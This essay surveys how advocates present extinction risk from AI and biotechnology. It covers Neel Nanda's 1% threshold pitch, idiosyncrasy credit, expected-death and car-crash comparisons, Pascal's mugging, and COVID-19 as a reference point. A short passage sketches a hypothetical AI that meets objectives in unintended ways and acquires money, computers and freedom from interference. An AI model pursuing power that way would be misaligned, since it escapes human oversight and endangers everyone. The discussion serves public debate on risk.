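# Ways of presenting extinction risk from AI and biotechnology so that it sounds less strange

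## Why a 1% chance of human extinction sounds strange

In 2022 Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, wrote that the case for working on extinction risk rests mostly on two claims: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that biotechnology has at least a 0.1% chance. He called both claims really weird and said people are right to be sceptical when they first hear them.

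He was writing for effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. Much of the debate about extinction began there. Parts of the movement put major resources into preventing extinction, and they need help from people who have never thought about it, including officials, engineers, voters and their own relatives. Framing a claim means choosing the words, comparisons, numbers and order in which to present it, without changing the claim itself. Advocates have argued about how to frame extinction risk since at least 2014, and much of the argument is about why the claim sounds odd.

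### What the claims mean

Nanda wrote of "x-risk", short for existential risk, in his summary and of human extinction in his main text. Extinction means that everybody dies, including, as he pointed out, Australian farmers and people in nuclear submarines. Existential risk is broader. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 and, according to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page, used it to mean a threat that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, lists extinction as only one of four classes. The others are a civilisation that stops developing for good, one that matures in a hopelessly flawed form, and one that matures well and then ruins itself.

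Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explained why philosophers want a wider term than "extinction". Humanity will eventually die out, if only with the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe must be dying out early. Several outcomes that leave people alive look about as bad as early extinction. Her examples include a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, and an oppressive world government that technology makes permanent.

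Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human control over the future, with or without mass death. If AI systems permanently took over every government and army but kept people alive and fed, humanity would be disempowered without being extinct. By Bostrom's definition, this would be an existential catastrophe if it closed off most of what people could have gone on to do.

The United States Congress used a narrower definition. Its Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, defined existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. The Act reserved "global catastrophic risk" for events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation on a global scale, and Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) used both terms this way in the research institute RAND's report responding to the Act. Under these definitions,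 the well-fed captives of the last paragraph would be victims of a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A philosopher and an official can therefore understand "existential risk" to mean different events. Many surveys add to the confusion by asking about extinction and disempowerment together, so the resulting figure is not the chance that everyone dies.

P(doom) is the loosest of these terms. It means a person's own probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe, but definitions and time limits vary between speakers. The term began as shorthand on internet forums, spread in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4, and reached a mass audience in September 2026.

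An insurer works out the chance of a house fire by counting fires. Nobody can count human extinctions or run the century a hundred times, so none of these percentages is a frequency. Bostrom instead uses probability to mean the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on the evidence now available. In his example, a traveller who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in a cave has good reason to treat the cave as dangerous, even if it is in fact empty. In this sense, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% claims to be about as confident of it as of drawing the only black ball from an urn of a hundred.

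Beliefs of this kind seldom fall to almost nothing, because the analysis behind a very low figure may itself be wrong. The total has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound analysis) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed analysis) × P(flawed)

Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis contains a hidden flaw, and one chance in a hundred of disaster if it does, the possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of one in 100,000, ten thousand times the original figure. That is still far below 1%, and the inputs are again judgements. Bostrom reported in 2013 that people who had examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%, and he conceded that these estimates relied heavily on subjective judgement. People who choose to examine the question are probably more worried than most to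 begin with.

### Where the strangeness comes from

Every past prediction of the end of the world has been wrong. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* acknowledges this, even though PauseAI campaigns for a pause in AI development. A listener who groups warnings about AI with those of doomsday cults is using a reasonable rule of thumb. Its weakness is that the record would look the same whether or not the danger were real, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction. Bostrom argues that humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years is good evidence that asteroids and supervolcanoes will not kill everyone in the next hundred years, but hardly any evidence about technologies that did not exist for nearly all of that time.

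Films make the risk from AI sound even stranger. Most people know the idea from stories in which the machine is evil, the hero finds its weak spot and humanity survives. PauseAI says that safety researchers fear nothing of the sort, but the resemblance is enough to make people laugh, as they did on camera when the subject first came up at the White House.

The arithmetic also puts some people off. Bostrom takes a deliberately low estimate of the number of human lives still to come on Earth, 10¹⁶. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, then gives an expected gain of 10⁸ lives. With a stake that large, nearly any probability, however small, outweighs nearly any alternative, and many people take this as a sign that the method has gone wrong. They object that a tiny probability of an enormous stake should not dictate what one does, a problem philosophers call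 Pascal's mugging. One per cent is not tiny in this sense. PauseAI multiplies it by only the 8 billion people now alive and still gets 80 million expected deaths. But someone new to the subject who hears "small chance, end of everything" has little reason to distinguish a 1% chance from a minuscule one.

Bostrom's calculation also rests on moral philosophy that few listeners know. It gives people who do not yet exist the same weight as people who do, an assumption that often goes with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly in deciding what to do now. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills 100%. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He saw it between the two wars, because only the second would end human history. Greaves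 shows how much the badness of extinction depends on the moral theory used. Extinction is enormously bad if one adds up the welfare of everybody who will ever live. It is less clearly so on "person-affecting" views, which tie the badness of an outcome to the people it is bad for, and some writers think that an early end to humanity would be a net gain because of what humans do to other species. Listeners can reject all of this philosophy and still not want to die, so a speaker who opens with it starts an unnecessary argument before making the claim about probability.

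Nanda pointed out a simpler obstacle, which is that the world does not look like one where most smart people believe in a 1% chance of extinction. If the risk were that high, we would expect finance ministers to talk of little else. Their silence is evidence against the risk, but it has other causes too. Jeff Clune, an AI researcher quoted by PauseAI, recalled that it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, said ego delayed his own change of mind, because it is very hard to accept that the work of decades might endanger humanity.

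People also dislike thinking about their own deaths, and human extinction would include the deaths of their children. PauseAI lists denial among the ways people cope, along with carrying on as normal during a disaster. On 11 September 2001, survivors in the World Trade Center waited six minutes on average before leaving, and about a thousand people stopped to shut down computers and finish other office tasks. These tendencies could equally explain why someone dismisses a false warning, but PauseAI takes the danger as established and uses them only to explain why people dismiss a true one.

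### A limited budget for odd ideas

If the claim already meets this much resistance, a speaker might at least avoid adding to it. The speaker risks losing what Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, called "idiosyncrasy credit", the good impressions that other members of a group have of a person. Hollander proposed that this credit determines how far the person can depart from the group's expectations before the others impose sanctions. Competence and early conformity raise it, and visible deviations reduce it. At zero, the others no longer regard the person as a member. Each person has separate credit with each group. In Hollander's examples, which reflect the 1950s, an American who publicly espoused Communism would soon use up his credit, and a fraternity man might do so by growing a beard. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how much credit any particular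 opinion uses up.

Peter Wildeford, then writing as Peter Hurford, set out much the same idea on the EA Forum in *You have a set amount of "Weirdness Points". Spend them wisely* (2014), and learned of the psychologists' term from a commenter. He imagined someone who urges friends to give half their income to an AI research institute, go vegan, arrange to have their bodies frozen after death and demand open borders. He thought this person would meet a lot of resistance and would do better to push one idea. He counted odd clothes as using up points too. He also wondered whether EA organisations should leave AI risk to the specialists and not talk about it much themselves. He did not think his evidence was very strong. The essayist Gwern similarly writes of an "idiosyncrasy budget", and credits the economist Robin Hanson with the advice to conform in most things and choose carefully when not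 to.

A speaker with a single odd view can still lose an audience by skipping steps. LessWrong's *Inferential Distance* page defines inferential distance as the number of steps or concepts one person must share with another before getting a point across. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007) that people habitually underestimate this distance. He traced the habit to human evolution in bands of at most 200, where everyone had the same background knowledge and one step of explanation was enough. His example is a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation and expects that to settle the matter. A listener who never learned to value simplicity in theories finds the remark mildly interesting and the biologist arrogant. Yudkowsky wrote that when an audience sees no support for a statement, it just thinks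 the speaker is crazy. His evolutionary explanation is a guess, for which he offered no data, but the everyday observation that people underestimate the distance holds without it.

To get from "chatbots are useful" to "AI may kill everyone," a listener has to accept that machines could surpass people, that they might pursue goals nobody intended, and that people might then fail to stop them. Yudkowsky's remedy is to supply the missing steps, but Nanda observed that each added step is another place to lose the listener.

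Critics of Wildeford's advice have mostly objected to the words "set amount". In Hollander's account the amount is not fixed, since people earn credit as well as spend it. Those of high standing lose less than marginal members for the same offence, and a leader whom the group expects to innovate can lose status by playing safe. *The economy of weirdness*, another essay on the EA Forum, adds that one odd view can make the next easier to accept. Plans to freeze the dead look less far-fetched once a listener knows that the speaker also expects computers to run human minds. Someone who already likes a speaker for opposing the minimum wage will probably like the next free-market proposal too. Strangeness divides people, which can help a speaker who needs a few keen supporters and can do without the other 90%. However, people who dislike the speaker may come to dislike the cause.

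Which account is right probably depends on the audience. A researcher who wants ten graduate students to change fields can succeed even if everyone else in the lecture hall dismisses her. A witness before a parliamentary committee needs most of the room to find her sensible, so Wildeford's advice to limit strange claims seems better for her.

### Whether to sound less strange at all

In May 2022 a post on the EA Forum argued that effective altruism could sound less weird if its members wanted it to. The author had met some members who thought the matter unimportant and others who thought the ideas so odd in themselves that no honest wording would help. In response, the author suggested introducing AI risk with an AI that does what its user asked by a means the user would have forbidden. The paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that destroys everything to make more paperclips, could come later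 or be left out. The author also suggested calling pandemics one of the world's highest-priority risks because they could kill hundreds of millions of people, and not insisting on extinction where the word only overwhelms people.

One reader objected that different dangers call for different remedies. Someone who fears only that AI products will misbehave can sensibly ask for a safe fallback mode, a ban on autonomous weapons or simpler software that follows a list of rules, but the reader thought most of these would do little against an AI that could kill everyone. The same reader doubted that many people could soften the wording and keep the meaning. The reader first guessed that about 50 people in the world could do this for AI risk, then lowered the guess to about 30 after asking some people to try. Jargon doesn't help, because it makes the claim sound milder only when listeners mistake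 it for something else. For example, they hear talk of a system with unwanted goals as a worry about biased software.

A defender of the post suggested a milder message, that AI might be hard to control and some experts therefore think it could be really dangerous. The objector replied that "really dangerous" also describes a chess-playing robot that breaks a child's finger. The defender agreed that the phrase covers both that and the end of the world, but imagined a student who comes to one meeting, never returns, and years later makes decisions at Google about the strategy of DeepMind, its AI laboratory. The defender thought it would be better for that student to remember the milder message than to remember only something about AI killing us all and think of robot wars.

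Each of them identified a different part of the problem. A speaker can drop the jargon, the paperclips and the moral philosophy without changing the claim, which is that everyone could die. A listener who agrees with a version that leaves out this possibility has not accepted Nanda's 1% or any other estimate of the risk.

Advocates differ on how to present the risk. Nanda would ask people to accept only that the probability is small. Others explain the risk from biotechnology by referring to COVID-19, which their listeners remember. For AI, many compare the danger to familiar ones such as nuclear war and cite experts who are worried. Some begin with harms that people already see and discuss extinction later, if at all. Others say outright that AI may kill everyone, because they expect candour to be persuasive. Some would leave out the percentage because they doubt that anyone can give an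 honest one.

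## Asking people to accept only a small probability

In *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*, Nanda tried to make the case easier to accept by asking people to agree only with a threshold claim, meaning a claim that a probability is at least a given figure. He gave two figures, 1% for AI and 0.1% for engineered pandemics, and thought a speaker needs to justify only one of them before suggesting that someone spend a career on the problem. His best estimate for AI was 10–20%, but he did not need listeners to agree with it.

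The argument has a moral premise and a practical one. The moral premise is that a 1% chance of everyone dying within a lifetime matters on most reasonable views. Nanda offered himself as an example. He worked full-time on AI safety even though he was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise the sum of everyone's welfare), cared more about people alive now than about people in the distant future, and did not really call himself a longtermist.

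Nanda assumed that newcomers will put up with only so many odd claims. If they will accept just one, he wanted it to be the probability of extinction. He guessed that people who accept the probability but reject longtermism will still agree with most of what EA organisations recommend, while people who accept longtermism but think the danger negligible will not. He concluded that introductions should leave longtermism and the huge numbers of future lives until later, and concentrate on whether the danger is real. He had in mind introductory courses and conversations of at least ten minutes with someone interested.

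Readers of the post offered only anecdotes for and against this. One, who had just finished an eight-week introductory course, had got badly stuck on the weeks about longtermism and existential risk and begun to wonder whether EA was for them. Another had found that people on such courses accept longtermism fairly easily and have more trouble with the claims about AI. This reader added that Nanda's argument about AI takes more than a page, while the case for longtermism takes a few sentences. Nobody in the discussion had compared the two introductions on similar groups.

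David Krueger, an AI researcher who posts online as capybaralet, had earlier built his case around three claims. The first was that advanced AI increases the risk of human extinction by a non-trivial amount, for example 1%. He wanted to choose a few beliefs and argue for them quickly, clearly, persuasively and honestly. One reader objected that even the best forecasters probably cannot tell 1% from 0.1%, and that everyone else cannot tell 1% from 0.00001%. Krueger replied that he had meant more than 1%, and had given a number only because people understand "non-trivial" so differently.

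Another reader defended Krueger by saying that every figure in that range would justify more research. This is true only if the stakes include an enormous future, and the reader did have an inter-galactic civilisation in mind. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, a 0.00001% risk comes to 800 expected deaths and a 1% risk to 80 million. Nanda's argument doesn't rely on longtermism, so it works only if the probability is somewhere near 1%.

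### The short case for AI

Nanda began his case with the human brain. Evolution had four billion years to produce general intelligence, but its search was very inefficient and tightly constrained, since brains use a lot of energy and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Nanda thought it highly plausible that engineers could do better, and he saw no reason why machines should stop at the human level.

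He then compared humanity's possible future to the present situation of gorillas. People have no malice toward gorillas, but gorillas survive essentially because people want them to. If AI systems became much more capable than people, human survival might similarly depend on those systems' goals.

Giving a system the right goals is hard. AI systems mostly behave like searches for whatever meets an objective, and they can meet it in ways their designers did not expect. Power also helps with most goals, so a system with almost any large aim has a reason to acquire money, computers and freedom from interference, even if nobody intended it to. Nanda was most worried about a system that is better than people at some important tasks, can make and carry out plans, and understands what it could do with power over people.

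All this has to happen within his lifetime for the 1% to be right. In 2022 he saw a good chance that language models would scale up to human-level intelligence and beyond. If they did not, there was time for another approach to succeed, because the field was less than 70 years old and took 10 to 30 years to work through each major approach.

Nanda did not think this argument was obviously sound, and his low threshold leaves room for a lot of doubt. Suppose a listener breaks the argument into four steps: AI that surpasses people arrives in time, its goals conflict with ours, it seeks power, and it succeeds in a way that kills everyone. If the listener gives each step a one in three chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 1.2%. The listener then accepts Nanda's claim despite thinking that each step is more likely to fail than not. If the listener gives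 each step a one in five chance, the total is 0.16% and the listener rejects the claim.

One reader who expected human-level AI within a century objected to the comparison with gorillas. The reader suggested that an AI 50% smarter than a person might be only as useful as about two people, that each further gain in intelligence might be much harder to achieve than the last, and that some problems, such as forecasting the weather, are limited by a shortage of measurements that intelligence can't fix. On this view, the true risk might be one in a billion. Others replied that human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but four chimpanzees are not equal to one person, and that software can copy itself billions of times. This exchange was about whether the danger exists, which is the discussion Nanda wanted newcomers to have.

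Some people will not accept even a small probability of doom. *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* is a debate between Liron Shapira and Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host who expects AI to begin improving itself within a year. Narayanan gives a 5% chance that by 2050 all humans will have discarded their bodies for silicon ones, but he puts the chance of doom by then at "literally zero". He argues that no single system can take control of the future, because many parties are building AI and somebody has to pay for every data centre. He accepts most of what Nanda says about capability but rejects the last step, so further evidence of fast progress will not change his mind.

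A short case is also hard to write. Linch (2026), a writer on the EA Forum, reviewed earlier introductions to the risk and found too many details, overcomplicated analogies, jargon, and replies to objections that only insiders would raise. Many also sounded like science fiction, which Linch thought unnecessary by 2026. Linch then tried to write the simplest case for AI catastrophe, but admitted that it still had extra details, some jargon, and some replies to absent critics.

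### Expected deaths and the cost of saving a life

Expected deaths are the number of deaths an event would cause multiplied by its probability. A 1% risk of extinction spread evenly over 50 years is about 1 in 5,000 each year. For 8 billion people, that is 1.6 million expected deaths a year.

*Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016) quotes a yearly risk of 1 in 9,395 of dying in a car crash. At that rate, crashes would kill about 850,000 people a year in a population of 8 billion. By Nanda's minimum figure, AI is therefore nearly twice as dangerous as cars.

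The two totals describe very different risks, because cars kill people every year, while AI would kill either nobody or everybody. Sandman, a risk communication consultant, compares two hazards. Hazard A kills 50 anonymous people a year across a country, and Hazard B has a one in ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people in the next decade. Both come to 50 expected deaths a year, but he says people will probably tolerate A and certainly not B. By that standard, expected deaths understate how much people should mind a risk of extinction.

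A commenter on Nanda's post used the same method to estimate the cost of saving a life. The commenter supposed that $100 billion would reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and counted seven generations of 8 billion people as lost if extinction happened:

$100 billion ÷ (7 × 8 billion × 0.001) ≈ $1,800 per life

The commenter compared this with about $4,500 per life for the Malaria Consortium, a charity that gives children preventive medicine, and judged the two figures similar because the extinction figure was so uncertain. Somebody who gives little weight to the far future might then do as much good by earning money and donating it to ordinary charities. Someone replied that the same reduction would cost less than $10 billion, or $180 a life, citing among other things another forum member's estimate, made after a few hours' thought. Someone else expected the next $10 billion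 to reduce the risk by a full percentage point, at about $18 a life, though later money would achieve much less.

Seven generations still includes a great many people who do not exist yet. Leaving them out makes every figure seven times higher:

| Cost of reducing the risk by 0.1 points | Cost per life, seven generations | Cost per life, people alive now |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1,800 | $12,500 |
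| $10 billion | $180 | $1,250 |
| $1 billion | $18 | $125 |

If only people alive now count, work to prevent extinction saves more expected lives per dollar than malaria medicine as long as reducing the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points costs less than about $36 billion. Some guesses in the discussion are above that figure and others are below it. Researchers can compare malaria deaths with and without the medicine, but nobody can check afterwards whether spending $10 billion reduced the chance of extinction by 0.1 points.

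Nanda thought the calculation missed the main shortage, which in 2022 was people. He said it was very hard to turn billions of dollars into useful work on AI safety, so someone able to do the work would lose a lot by leaving it to earn money for charity.

### Planes and bridges

Nanda also used a more familiar comparison, writing that even people who reject calculations of expected deaths want the risk of a plane crashing or a bridge collapsing to be far below 0.1%. At an airport with 1,000 departures a day, a 0.1% risk of crashing on each flight would mean an average of one crash a day, and a 1% risk would mean ten.

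A commenter offered a more personal version, in which a doctor tells you that you have a 10% chance of catching the next wave of COVID-19 and, because of your blood type and DNA, a 10% chance of dying if you do. That makes your risk of death 1%, and you would probably go to a lot of trouble to reduce it.

Both examples show that people already act to prevent accidents that will probably never happen to them, without needing a theory about future generations. But the risk from a plane is per flight, while Nanda's 1% is over a lifetime. On Sandman's figure for crashes, someone who lives to 80 has about a 0.85% chance of dying on the road. Most people know that driving is dangerous and do it anyway, so people do accept risks of around 1%, although a car crash doesn't kill the rest of humanity.

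Engineers also know how often planes crash because they have records of past flights. A regulator can set a standard and check whether an airline meets it. Nanda's 1% estimate is a judgement about something that has never happened, and a listener who trusts crash statistics has no comparable reason to trust it.

A passenger can also decide not to board, whereas nobody can opt out of an AI that other people build. If anything, this makes the risk harder to accept. Sandman lists coercion among the things that make people angry about a danger regardless of its size.

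We can wait for a safer plane because a flight's benefits are modest, but AI might cure diseases, and people could die waiting for those cures. A critic of Nanda's post estimated the effect of a ten-year pause in AI development, assuming it would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe from 2% to 1%. About 68 million people a year will die during that period. If AI-enabled medicine could have saved them, the pause would lead to about 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of the world's population, while lowering everyone's risk by one percentage point. Counting only people alive today, the pause would do more harm than good.

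The result assumes that AI would otherwise have prevented every death in those ten years, including deaths from old age. On the critic's numbers, the pause would save as many expected lives as it lost if AI would have prevented about one death in eight. Nanda replied that most people care about their grandchildren and about humanity continuing, and that many regard death in old age as natural. He also said he had not been arguing for a pause. Most of what he wanted, such as safety research and better testing, would delay AI's benefits far less. The critic's objection is therefore serious for a campaigner who argues for stopping AI solely because of a 1% risk, but much less serious for someone who wants more safety researchers.

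### The car-crash comparison of 2016

Comparing extinction with car crashes has gone wrong before. In 2016 the Global Priorities Project, a group that studied global catastrophes, wrote in a report that most people were over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. Robinson Meyer then built an article in The Atlantic around the claim. Sandman explains that the group took its figure for the chance of human extinction, 0.1% a year, from the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change.

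An extinction risk that sounds small, such as 0.1% a year, adds up to about 9.5% over a century, because the chance of surviving 100 such years is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. A risk of 0.1% a year is also five times the yearly risk implied by Nanda's 1%.

The Stern Review had assumed 0.1% in a model, as part of a discussion of how much weight to give to future generations, and had not estimated this risk. The main text of the 2016 report said that the Stern Review "suggested" the figure, and a full-page quotation in the same report called it an "estimate". The definitions also differed, since the Stern figure was for human extinction and the report counted any event that killed at least a tenth of the world's population. A critic on Tumblr traced the mistake, the Global Priorities Project admitted it, and The Atlantic corrected its article, but its correction note misstated the number as .01.

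Anyone who says AI is twice as likely to kill you as a car is open to the same criticism. The comparison is only as reliable as the 1% estimate, and dividing that estimate by 50 years makes it look more like a statistic without adding any evidence. Nanda at least gave his reasons for the 1% and said how uncertain he was. A listener who hears only the comparison will probably assume somebody measured both risks.

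Sandman doubted that a sound figure would have persuaded many more people. He thinks people mostly judge a risk to be serious because they are upset about it, and that teaching them statistics does "shockingly little good". He says people began wearing seat belts mainly to set an example for their children, and more to avoid a fine than to avoid being killed. He bases this on four decades of consulting and reports no controlled test. Nanda, however, was writing for an unusual audience of people willing to sit through a ten-minute argument about how to do the most good, who may well care whether a risk is 1% or 0.1%.

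### Pascal's mugging

The objection known as Pascal's mugging takes its name from a thought experiment. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You are almost certain that he is lying. But whatever tiny chance you give him of being honest, he can promise a reward so large that handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it. Most people conclude that something is wrong with choosing by expected value if it leads you to hand over the wallet.

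Nanda replied that a 1% chance is small but nowhere near that small. He was much more sceptical of arguments that rely on probabilities like one in ten billion. At that probability, extinction would cause 0.8 expected deaths among people now alive, and only a vast future population could make it a priority. The mugger has to keep raising the reward to make up for the low probability, whereas a 1% risk of extinction is a priority even if we count only people now alive.

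A commenter thought Nanda was looking at the wrong probability. In the commenter's view, someone choosing a career should consider the chance that their own work makes the difference between extinction and survival, and that chance is tiny. Nanda guessed elsewhere in the discussion that the whole movement could reduce the risk by about a tenth. If the risk is 1% and 10,000 people share the work equally, each has a one in ten million chance of being the person who saves the world, which does sound like the mugger's offer.

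Nanda answered that many ordinary causes work this way. Someone who gives up chicken will usually have no effect on how many chickens a company raises, because companies change production in large steps. Occasionally, losing one more customer leads the company to cut production, so the average effect per customer is about the total effect divided by the number of customers. In the example of 10,000 people, the group saves 8 million expected lives, or 800 per person. People routinely act on chances like the group's one in a thousand, whereas the mugger's promise stays incredible however many people pay him. The defence depends on Nanda's guess about what the movement can achieve, for which he gave no evidence.

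Other readers objected to how people use the number. One stopped listening to any sentence that began "but if there's even a 1% chance that". Another had seen many estimates that were wrong by a factor of more than 100, and wanted a solid reason to believe in 1% rather than 0.001%. When others pressed the point, the objection narrowed to claims of 1% made without evidence. Someone who has studied the question and is confident of at least 1% would be justified in acting on it. A defender of Nanda's argument conceded that it is fairly easy to come up with wrong ideas that seem 1% likely, so people should be somewhat reluctant to act on them. The same caution is useful for speakers, because Nanda meant the threshold to be the conclusion of an argument, and people often say "even a 1% chance" without giving one.

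### What a low number costs

A listener who hears "at least 1%" may reasonably conclude that the speaker thinks the danger is remote. Nanda's best estimate in 2022 was ten to twenty times higher. By September 2026 he was a research scientist at Google DeepMind and had put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% or more. He gave that figure in an interview for a series that the nonprofit Palisade Research made with current and former AI company staff. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, he called it "ridiculously high". The newer claim still gives a threshold, but one ten times higher.

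Palisade's interview series shows how much the public conversation has changed, though it is no guide to what researchers in general believe. SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, reported that Palisade had found people through its own contacts, admitted that the sample was unrepresentative, and had published 12 of its 22 interviews. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected figures of over 10% from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, 10–20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, though they were not all estimating the same outcome. Somebody who has heard those numbers may find 1% reassuring, and some evidence suggests that a low figure from experts lowers people's own estimates. Even in 2022, a commenter who had tried a similar pitch warned that many people, when asked, already give a figure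 above 1%. Saying 1% while believing 10% also raises the separate question of whether the pitch is misleading.

Sandman's experience suggests that the effect varies with the listener. He describes people who are torn about an awful but unlikely risk as being on a seesaw. When a speaker stresses either how awful or how unlikely it is, they respond with the other, so stressing that the chance is only 1% may alarm them more than dwelling on the deaths. But people with no opinion tend to accept whatever the speaker emphasises, and they take "only 1%" to mean that they can stop worrying. Most of the newcomers Nanda wanted to reach were probably in this second group. Sandman adds that people often round "extremely unlikely" down to "impossible", especially when the disaster is bigger than any they have heard of.

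Commenters repeatedly pointed out that a listener can accept the 1% and still not know whether anything can be done about it. One noted that specialists disagree about how much AI safety research makes anyone safer, and that many people think careless work on AI or biotechnology would increase the danger. Sandman found that people who think nothing can be done either stop caring or refuse to think about the subject, and that telling them again how serious it is does not help. Such listeners need a reason to share Nanda's hope of a one-tenth reduction, and his short case does not give one.

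Someone might also accept that AI is dangerous and respond by building it. One commenter thought there was a fairly compelling story that DeepMind and OpenAI were both founded by people who accepted several, but not all, of the premises about AI risk. The commenter worried that people who agree about the probability but not about the moral stakes might accept some extra risk to humanity in return for more power for themselves. The comment gives no evidence about the founders' beliefs, but it does cast doubt on Nanda's expectation that people who agree about the probability will mostly agree about what to do.

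Leaving out longtermism also weakens the claim that preventing extinction should come before other causes. If the loss of humanity's whole future counts, extinction is so much worse than any other disaster that hardly any other cause could matter as much as preventing it. If only people alive now count, preventing extinction has to be compared on cost with malaria medicine, and the answer depends on guesses about what $10 billion would buy. Nanda himself listed climate change, global poverty and factory farming as problems that a reasonable person could consider bigger. A critic said this undid his claim that longtermism makes no important difference to what people should do. Nanda answered that he often met people who thought AI safety was delusional, but very rarely met anyone who agreed with him about the danger and still put another cause first.

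The critic was right about people who are already choosing between causes. A student deciding between malaria and AI safety could choose differently depending on whether they accept longtermism, and people who sign up for EA courses often face that choice. An engineer who has never thought about these causes needs only to believe that the danger is real and that she can help. By the end of the exchange, Nanda was content for the courses to keep some longtermism, as long as it came after the material on the risks and nobody had to accept it to work on them.

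## Explaining the biotechnology risk through COVID-19

Nanda begins the argument for his second claim, that biotechnology has at least a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, with COVID-19, which his listeners remember. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that people do not engage with warnings of extinction from AI partly because they have no reference point for it in their own lives. COVID-19 gives them a reference point for pandemics.

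Pandemics also come to mind without prompting. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They estimated that 37% of the public would name pandemics and 9% would name AI. When the pollster YouGov offered people a list of threats in 2023, 29% picked pandemics and 17% picked AI. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may find extinction from AI plausible only once someone else mentions it, or may think of it but keep quiet for fear of looking silly. Neither seems to stop people from naming pandemics. Answers to Elsey and Moss's question don't show how likely people think these disasters are, since everyone was asked for three.

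Nanda wrote in 2022 that he hoped his claim about the risk from biotechnology seemed a lot more reasonable than it would have in 2019. He began with COVID-19, which by his figure had killed 15 million people and disrupted almost everyone's life for two years. He then asked readers to imagine COVID-19 with the fatality rate of smallpox, about 30%, or a version that, like the 1918 influenza, was deadliest to healthy young adults. Natural diseases have already had both features, so this step requires no new technology. He turned last to engineered pathogens, which someone might release by accident, as an act of terrorism or in a war. He thought they could cause a pandemic far worse than any natural one.

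Each step changes one thing about an event the listener lived through, whereas the argument for AI risk requires people to imagine a kind of agent that has never existed. A policy paper from Harvard's Belfer Center follows the same order, starting with the supply chains and health systems that buckled in March 2020 and then describing a hypothetical attack by one determined person with minimal training.

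Letters containing anthrax, posted in 2001, had a similar effect on officials. *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019) describes how doctors and public health experts had struggled until then to convince policymakers that bioterrorism was a serious danger.

Experience can also make a danger seem manageable. The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness* (2025) covered over 10,000 British adults in spring 2025. According to CIR Magazine, just over half said a pandemic in their area would have a large or very large impact on them personally, compared with 65% for war. Nearly all had lived through COVID-19, but few can have lived through a war at home. Some may have concluded that they would get through the next pandemic too, though the survey did not test this.

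### Where the sequence breaks

According to Nanda, COVID-19 killed about 0.2% of the world's population. A disease with a 30% fatality rate that infected everyone on Earth would kill 2.4 billion people and leave 5.6 billion alive. A disease that killed 99% of humanity would still leave 80 million people, more than the population of Britain. Extinction would require those 80 million to die too, including farmers in remote places, submarine crews and people in bunkers. A listener's memory of COVID-19 does not suggest how a disease would reach all of them.

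Many specialists also think of disasters that people would survive. In 2017, Schoch-Spana and colleagues interviewed 44 experts from 11 countries about biological events that could affect the whole species or radically change the course of civilisation. Most of them readily named natural pandemics, such as the Black Death. Those who named engineered pathogens said that humanity had adapted and moved on after every natural pandemic so far, so a permanent loss would probably require something new. One interviewee set the threshold for "existential" at 5 billion deaths, which would leave about 3 billion people alive.

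Nanda conceded that it was unclear whether an engineered pathogen could kill everyone. He thought it plausible that one could, and also plausible that a pandemic that killed 99% of people would later lead to extinction. This uncertainty partly explains why his figure is ten times lower than the one for AI. He also said that biology was not his field, that he had thought about it much less, and that he found it easier to see how AI would cause extinction. He did not explain this last point, but one likely reason is that an AI system with a reason to get rid of people could search for survivors, while a disease has no goals and spreads only to those who come into contact with it.

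He did not think the difference between killing almost everyone and killing everyone mattered much unless one was a longtermist. Extinction would kill the 8 billion people now alive, and a pandemic that killed 99% of them would kill 7.92 billion. If only those deaths count, extinction is about 1% worse. A longtermist would agree with Parfit that the last 1% of deaths matters more than all the others, because it would end human history.

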